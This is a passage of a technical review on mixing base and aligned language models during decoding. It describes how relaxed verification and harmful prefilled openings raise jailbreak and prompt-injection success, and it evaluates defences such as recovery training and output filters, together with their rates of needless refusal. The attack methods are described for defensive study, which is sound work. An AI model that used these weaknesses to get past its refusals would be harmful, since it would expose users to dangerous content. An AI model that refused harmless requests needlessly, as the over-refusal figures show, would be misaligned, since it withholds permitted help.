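| Allowed set, at least a tenth of the top probability | 100% |
| Judge that approves the complying word | 5% |

The allowed set can fail abruptly, even though it looks safest here. If the aligned model gave refusing a probability of 0.90 and complying 0.10, complying would enter the set, and the chance of a refusal would drop from 100% to the base model's 5%.

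Capping the draft model's excess probability works well on ordinary tasks. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* paired a 72-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model and tested variants of lenience on programming problems. Versions with the cap solved 75% to 76% of the problems, about the same as exact checking. Versions that averaged the two models' distributions at the tokens with excess probability solved as few as 50%. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, multilingual knowledge and tool use, but not refusals.

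### How relaxed checking affects safety

In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how relaxed checking affects safety. They are a different group from the developers of Any-Depth Alignment. They tested six relaxed methods, each at settings from strict to permissive, with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as target models and much smaller models from the same families as draft models. Two tests measured resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get around safety training, and prompt injections, which try to replace the model's task with another. Two more measured programming and mathematical ability.

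The scores below measure how much of the target model's advantage each system kept. A score of 1 matches the target model and 0 matches the draft model. The relaxed scores are averages over all six methods and their settings.

| Test | Qwen, exact | Qwen, relaxed | Llama, exact | Llama, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Prompt injections | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
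| Programming | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Converted back to raw values, the jailbreak success rate rose from 10.5% for Qwen3-8B alone to about 26% with relaxed checking, and from 8.5% to about 34% for Llama. Accuracy in mathematics fell by only three or four percentage points. A developer who tuned the check on mathematics alone could easily miss the loss of safety, because safety often began to decline when the system accepted around 30% of draft tokens, while performance on the ordinary tasks often did not decline until around 70%.

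The averages include some very permissive settings, and the methods differed widely. On jailbreaks with Qwen, one method kept 0.99 of the target model's advantage but was much slower than another, which kept 0.57. Exact checking should have scored 1 throughout, but it scored 0.91 on jailbreaks with Llama, which suggests that rounding or inconsistent grading by the AI judge also affected the results. With larger target models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, relaxed checking reduced programming scores more than resistance to jailbreaks.

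Exact checking made Qwen 1.65 times as fast on programming but only 1.05 times as fast on jailbreaks. This fits the refusal example, where only 8% of proposals passed. When the draft model tends to comply and the target model tends to refuse, the target rejects most proposals, so drafting saves little time. Relaxed checking is faster in these cases because it accepts proposals on which the two models disagree.

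Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between tasks with a bound on how far relaxed checking can change an average score $M$, measured from 0 to 1:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{relaxed}}[M] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{exact}}[M]\,\big| \le \sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t \, I_t$$

$\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the largest amount of probability that relaxed checking moves between tokens at position $t$, and $I_t$ is the most that the choice of token there can change the expected score. In the refusal example, relaxed checking moves 0.12 of the probability from refusing to complying. If that token determines whether the response is harmful, the harmful-response rate can rise by up to 12 percentage points. If the choice can change the expected score by only 0.01, the same shift can raise the rate by at most 0.12 percentage points.

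In the researchers' estimates, the shifts in probability were largest near the start of the response on every kind of task. The influence of a single token was also concentrated there on the safety tests, but it was spread more evenly in mathematics and programming.

The stronger evidence that early tokens caused the harm comes from an experiment in which the researchers applied the exact check to only the first tokens of each response, because an upper bound can't show causation. Checking one token raised Qwen's jailbreak score from 0.78 to 1.05. Llama's score rose only from 0.68 to 0.72 with one token checked, but reached about 1.00 with four. Checking only these early tokens hardly changed average speed.

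The Llama result is a reason to worry about BACo, which also protects only the first token and was tested mainly on Llama models. The comparison is indirect, because the draft model was a small chat model and the prompts were deliberate attacks. But BACo applies no check to later tokens, whereas the relaxed methods still applied some.

### Variety requires a looser check

Exact checking reproduces the aligned model's distribution, so it preserves both that model's refusals and its lack of variety. If the aligned model checked every base-written token exactly, the Llama-3-8B pair would average 2.58 distinct answers in ten attempts, the same as the aligned model alone.

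The system wouldn't be faster either. BACo's main experiments pair models of the same size, so drafting five tokens takes about as long as generating five with the aligned model, and checking them takes one more run of the aligned model. Those six runs produce at most six tokens, which the aligned model could have written by itself in about the same time.

To add variety, a scheme has to make some tokens more likely than the aligned model would, which means accepting proposals that the exact check would reject. The summer destination example shows how much lenience would add:

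| Next token | Aligned model and exact check | Base model | Lenience, $\ell = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowstone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Maine | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Savannah | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The setting that raised the effective number of choices from 1.4 to 2.2 also raised the chance of complying with the harmful request from 3% to 15%. The rule uses only the two models' probabilities, so it can't distinguish an unusual holiday destination from a decision to answer a harmful request.

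Tokens that fail the exact check can also improve a response. *Beyond the Target* (2026) describes CoSpec, a system that can keep a draft token when the two models disagree, depending on how much the token is expected to help the final result. CoSpec scored 92.1% on HumanEval, versus 89.6% for the target model alone, and ran about twice as fast. A similar rule for drafts from a base model would have to count a lost refusal as a bad result.

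A system could also apply the exact check only at the start of a response and a looser check afterwards. The opening would then be no more varied than the aligned model's, although that is where the base model could add the most variety. This would matter little for some requests, such as the one about reputed jobs, where BACo's answers varied only after a shared opening phrase.

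## Ways to keep refusals when a base model takes part

Exact checking keeps the aligned model's refusals but removes the variety a base model could add. A developer who wants both has to protect refusals some other way. Researchers have built several safeguards for aligned models under attack, and most could run alongside a router such as BACo's. The published tests of these safeguards don't include a base model that writes part of the response, so the results apply only where the safeguard would still work the same way.

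### Reserving more of the opening

BACo reserves one token for the aligned model. The simplest safeguard is to reserve more, for example by having the aligned model write the first eight tokens before the router starts. Eight tokens are enough for "I apologize, but I cannot". When a response began with that phrase, Llama-2's base model gave a harmful answer only 2.1% of the time.

In *No, Of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues studied attacks on models that companies let customers fine-tune. Training data that looks harmless can still weaken a model's refusals, and many of these attacks work by removing refusals from the first few tokens of a response. The researchers blocked such attacks by having an aligned model write the first few tokens and the weakened model write the rest. A base model would be in the weakened model's position if it continued a response that an aligned model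 had started. The researchers also showed that a refusal at the start of a response doesn't guarantee a safe continuation.

A single token can be enough to keep refusals if the aligned model also writes the rest of the response. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, collected 72 refusals from each of several aligned models and counted the first tokens. For most models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, every refusal began with "I". They then forced each response to begin with a token drawn from these counts and let the model continue normally.

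One of the attacks tested, PAIR, uses a language model to reword a request until the target model answers it. The forced token reduced PAIR's success rate against Vicuna from 88% to 6%. Forcing the neutral word "Hi" instead reduced it to 46%, so about half of the reduction came from the particular token. The method was weaker against ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a request inside another task. ReNeLLM still succeeded 46% of the time.

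Gu and colleagues' result doesn't apply to BACo-P. BACo's aligned model will usually begin its response to a harmful request with "I" anyway, so forcing that token would change little. In their experiment, the aligned model also wrote the second token, but BACo-P may switch to the base model at that point.

Another of their tests is more encouraging for base drafting. They designed an attack to make the model continue "I" with "am happy to help", which a base model might also write. None of the four aligned models gave a harmful answer to any of the 20 requests. In the published example, Llama-2-7B-Chat said it was happy to help, then wrote "However" and refused. The attack may not have produced the phrase every time, so the test shows that a model can still refuse after this opening, but not how often it does.

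Longer forced openings lowered the ratings of Llama-2-7B-Chat's ordinary answers more, by about 1.5% with one forced token, 11% with two and 23.5% with four, because the forced words began a refusal even when the request was harmless. An aligned model that writes its own opening wouldn't have this problem, since it would begin a poem or a recipe as usual.

Reserving the opening for the aligned model reduces variety. When asked for a reputed job, the aligned model would usually name the job within eight tokens, and most of its own answers were "Data Scientist". A long story would lose less variety, although its first few words can also determine who it is about.

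### Asking the aligned model first

A router could avoid most of that loss by protecting the opening only when the aligned model favours refusing. It could add up the aligned model's probabilities for all words that would continue a refusal:

$$m_t = \text{aligned} \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_{y \in R} P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid c_t) > \tau$$

$R$ is a list of refusal words and $\tau$ is a cutoff, such as 0.5. Unlike BACo-P-A, this rule would keep the base model out even when the aligned model divides its probability among several ways of refusing. But no list covers every refusal, and some of the words also appear in harmless text, such as "sorry" in a letter of apology.

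A more reliable method would be for the aligned model to write a draft of about 20 tokens by itself before the router starts. If the draft contains a refusal, the aligned model finishes the response. Otherwise the system discards the draft and BACo starts from the beginning, so responses to harmless requests stay just as varied. In Wang and colleagues' speed test, the aligned model wrote 40 tokens per second and BACo took 22.9 seconds per response. The draft would therefore add about half a second, or 2%, and the system could use one draft for all ten answers to the same request.

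The draft would also keep the aligned model's needless refusals. Before adding any safeguard, Gu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 41.2% of the XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Another gap remains when the aligned model answers a request carefully instead of refusing it. For example, it might explain in general terms how a poison affects the body and leave out the dose. The draft would then contain no refusal, and the base model could supply the dose.

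A system could also inspect the aligned model's internal state before the response begins. *J-Anchor* (2026) measures signs of harmfulness and refusal at that point and uses them to guide its interventions throughout the response. However, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states right after the prompt and became easier to separate as the response grew. Their data included disguised requests, which a check of the request alone would probably miss.

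### Training the aligned model to recover

If the opening goes wrong, the aligned model needs to be able to return to a refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to do this with 256 examples, each containing a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. In half of the training cases the refusal came at the start, as usual. In the other half it came after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ between 1 and 100. The training minimised

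$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse after a response has begun harmfully. The second uses ordinary requests $x'$ and the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
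|---|---|---|
| 5 supplied tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 supplied tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 40 supplied tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with unusual settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last row is the closest to base drafting, because nobody supplies an opening. After recovery training, the model could still start badly, but it went on to give a harmful answer much less often.

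Qi and colleagues found only a small loss of usefulness. An automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025), by a different group from BACo's developers, reports a larger loss from applying the same kind of training to Llama-2-7B. Needless refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 29.6%, and the score on school mathematics fell from 15.9% to 11.6%.

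Recovery training also protects less well as the harmful text gets longer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 47% to 61% of requests after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, though its training examples had contained at most 100 harmful tokens. The ordinary aligned model refused 0% to 1.3%. Later fine-tuning can also undo the training. Fifty steps on ordinary instructions reduced the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

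Recovery training lowers the probability of harmful continuations but can leave them ranked high enough that an unusual decoding method may still select them. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, addresses this by training the model to pay less attention to the harmful tokens already in its response. On attacks that exploit the ranking, this improved a standard harmfulness score by up to 4.7 times across three open models.

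The effect of lowering a harmful token's rank in the aligned model depends on the mixed-decoding scheme. In conformative decoding, the base model influences the choice among the aligned model's likely tokens, so a harmful token that drops far enough down the aligned model's ranking can no longer be chosen. In BACo, that ranking has no effect on the words the base model writes.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method designed mainly against attacks in the user's prompt. In tests that supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of the response, the method reduced the average attack success rate across several models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at or below 5.5% for three of the models, so it must have remained much higher for others. The paper concludes that some models may still need training on supplied openings.

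### Recovery needs control of the text

None of this training changes the base model. An aligned model trained to recover can refuse only when the router selects it to write, so the benefit depends on how often the router does so.

Suppose the aligned model writes each word with probability $a$, and each time it writes it has a probability $\rho$ of starting a refusal. The chance that it starts one within $n$ words is

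$$1-(1-a\rho)^n$$

The table uses invented values of 0.005 for a shallow model and 0.2 for a deep one, over 20 words.

| Share of words the aligned model writes | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 33.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the router splits the writing evenly between the aligned model and the base model, deepening the alignment helps almost as much as it would in ordinary generation. In a scheme like Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the base model writes everything after the opening, so deeper alignment can't help from that point on.

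The formula treats all positions alike, but BACo-P lets the aligned model write where the base model is confident, which is often in the middle of a set phrase. A refusal fits more naturally at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are possible and the base model is more likely to be writing. Recovery training partly compensates, because its examples break off at arbitrary points, even mid-sentence.

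A refusal can also fail after the aligned model has started it. If the aligned model writes "I" and the router then picks the next writer at random, then with the earlier example's figures, about half of the attempted recoveries would fail at the next word. A router could prevent this by letting the aligned model finish the sentence whenever it begins a refusal, which should reduce variety only slightly on harmless requests.

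Other questions remain even with such a rule. Qi and colleagues trained on unbroken stretches of harmful text, whereas a mixed response alternates between text from two models. Their training also doesn't cover openings that are vague but not yet harmful. A recovery-trained model might handle these more easily, since less of the response points towards compliance, but this needs testing.

### Rereading the response as it grows

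Zhang and colleagues found that a model often refuses when the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn appear again partway through a harmful response. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, uses this finding and doesn't depend on the router selecting the aligned model to write part of the response.

In the first version, the system pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system returns it and stops the response. Otherwise it deletes the copy and continues the original response. In the second version, a simple classifier reads the model's hidden state at the inserted marker and stops the response if the state looks harmful, so the model doesn't need to write any extra text.

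Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with recovery training and with two separate filter models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. The table shows how often each caught or refused a response that began with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The writing model was Gemma-2-9B.

| Safeguard | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
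| Reinserted marker, extra text | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Reinserted marker, classifier | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% |

The classifier caught nearly all harmful requests and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 6.2% for the version that writes extra text. It also worked on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when writing the extra text.

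This safeguard should carry over to mixed decoding better than recovery training does. The aligned model only has to read the response, whichever model wrote it, and under BACo-P-Punc it already reads the text to predict the next token. If the check adds text, the aligned model writes all of it, so the base model can't interrupt the refusal. Harmless responses keep their variety because the system discards everything the check adds.

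The checks would have to come more often than every 100 tokens. BACo's stories about a girl and her dog ranged from 46 to 150 tokens, so the shortest would have finished before the first check. Zhang and colleagues checked every 25 tokens in their tests of attacks through the prompt. At that interval, writing 20 extra tokens for each check would make the system generate 80% more tokens. The classifier took about 25 milliseconds per check, and BACo needed about 1.3 seconds to write 25 tokens, so the classifier would add around 2% to the generation time if the two timings are comparable.

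A few harmful tokens can still appear before the first check. A service that streams its answers would already have shown them to the user, so it still needs a protected opening even if checks are frequent. The classifier also needs access to the model's hidden states, which outside customers of a closed model don't have.

Nobody has measured how well the classifier works on text that a base model helped write. Zhang and colleagues trained it on responses in an assistant's style, so it might misclassify some of BACo's more unusual passages. A developer could retrain it on responses written partly by a base model, which would take much less compute than retraining either language model.

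### Making the decision before the answer

Before replying, the model in *ShallowDefend* writes one line assessing the user's intent and one line deciding whether to comply or refuse. During reinforcement learning, a simple rule gives a reward if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and the reply isn't empty.

The tests used attacks spread over several conversation turns. The table shows results for this version of the training. XSB is a second set of harmless requests that sound sensitive.

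| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to attacks | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Needless refusals, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Needless refusals, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Training made both models much safer, but also much more prone to needless refusals. Both refused more than half of the XSB requests, which would be a serious drawback in a system meant for open-ended writing.

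The experiments also suggest that reasoning before a reply helps mainly when it ends in a decision that the reply then follows. When the researchers removed the decision line and kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people the model did worse than one with no defence. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety much less, but it increased needless refusals.

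Reasoning gives a model another chance to detect harm, but what it does next still depends on its training. The reasoning models that Peng and colleagues tested varied widely in safety even when they did all their own reasoning, and gpt-oss, which also reasons before answering, lost most of its refusals after a short harmful opening.

A decision to refuse doesn't protect a reply that someone else helps to write. The researchers supplied a decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply. In models without the training, a handful of these tokens removed most of the safety. The trained Llama model stayed safe for more tokens, then gradually became less safe, while the training helped the Qwen model little. The paper excludes attackers with this much control from its threat model, but a base model that writes part of the reply has the same kind of control.

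A mixed system could use the decision as a switch instead. The aligned model would write the assessment and the decision by itself. After "refuse", it would write the whole reply, and after "comply", the router would start. This resembles the 20-token draft, but with a trained decision in place of a search for refusal words. The drawbacks would be two extra lines of text per request and the needless refusals. The system could hide the assessment from the base model to avoid narrowing the range of what it writes.

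### Reacting when two models disagree

Wang, Zhu and Cheng's method, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, uses disagreement between two models as a warning. A small model with recovery training drafts tokens for a larger aligned model without that training. The two usually agree on harmless requests. The small model tends to refuse harmful ones, so if an attack has led the large model to comply, the system has to reject many of the drafts.

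The system tracks the share of drafted tokens that survive in each group of $b$ tokens:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\text{accepted draft tokens in group } i}{b}$$

The method samples from a weighted combination of the two models' distributions, $(1-\alpha)P_{\text{large}} + \alpha P_{\text{small}}$, over a limited set of tokens. While $\beta_i$ is high, the set contains mostly tokens that both models rank highly, and the small model's weight, $\alpha$, is 0.3 in the Llama tests. When $\beta_i$ drops, the set expands to include either model's top tokens, and $\alpha$ rises to 0.8. If the large model gives refusing a probability of 0.10 and the small model gives it 0.95, the combined probability is 0.36 when $\beta_i$ is high and 0.78 when it is low.

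The next table shows how often an attack succeeded after supplying 20 tokens of a harmful answer. SafeDecoding is an earlier method that raises the probability of safe tokens only at the beginning of a response.

| Safeguard | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 32.4% | 68.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 34.5% | 30.6% | 68.8% |
| Recovery training of the large model | 4.5% | not tested | 26.7% |
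| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 5.8% | 5.5% | 10.3% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference, which shows that protecting only the opening has limited effect when a response already begins harmfully. The new method did about as well as recovery training on Llama-2-7B and better on Vicuna, although the small model had only 1.1 billion parameters. It raised needless refusals on XSTest only slightly, from 20.0% to 20.8%, and generation took 71% to 92% of the usual time per token. The clearest drawback was in mathematics, where Llama-2-13B's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

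The system starts in the first mode and can change modes only after a full group of tokens, so the large model has more weight than the small one during the opening. An aligned large model can use that weight to refuse, but a base model would often begin some other way. The small model would then depend on its recovery training from the start.

The warning signal would also be less clear, because base and aligned models differ on harmless requests too. In the earlier examples, an exact check would accept 8% of the base model's proposals after the harmful request and 40% after "You could visit". A cutoff between those values would separate these two cases, but the models might differ as much on a request for an unusual poem as on a harmful request. The system would then switch to its safer mode and lose the variety the user wanted. A small recovery-trained model that only monitored the text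 for refusals would avoid this, but the system would have to run a third model.

### Filtering the output

Wang and colleagues' advice to use standard content filters is the easiest to apply to BACo, because a filter checks the text itself, whichever model wrote it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian caught 91% to nearly 100% of harmful responses across four datasets.

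Those responses contained 500 tokens of clearly harmful text, and BACo's answers are often much shorter. The risk of a harmful answer getting past a filter also grows when a user asks for several answers. If 5% of answers are harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, each answer has a 0.25% chance of being harmful and getting through. Over ten answers, the chance of at least one is about 2.5% if the risks are independent. Starting from a base model with safer pretraining would lower that chance further.

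False alarm rates vary by filter and by subject. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3% of the harmless XSTest requests but 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Granite Guardian flagged 8.6% of the XSTest requests and 3.1% of the MMLU questions. Developers should measure false alarms on the kind of request their system will receive.

Checking a 10,000-token response took nearly half a second, so checking short answers adds little delay. Memory matters more, because a filter with 12 billion parameters needs about 24 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, on top of the 29 gigabytes that BACo used with two 8B models.

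When the filter flags a mixed response, the system could discard it and have the aligned model answer alone. A harmful request would then usually get the aligned model's own refusal, and a harmless one would get an ordinary answer with less variety. A fixed message such as "I can't help with that" would instead turn every false alarm into a needless refusal. In Wang and colleagues' speed test, the aligned model took 9.8 seconds per response, so even if the filter flagged 13% of answers, replacing them would add about 1.3 seconds per response on average.
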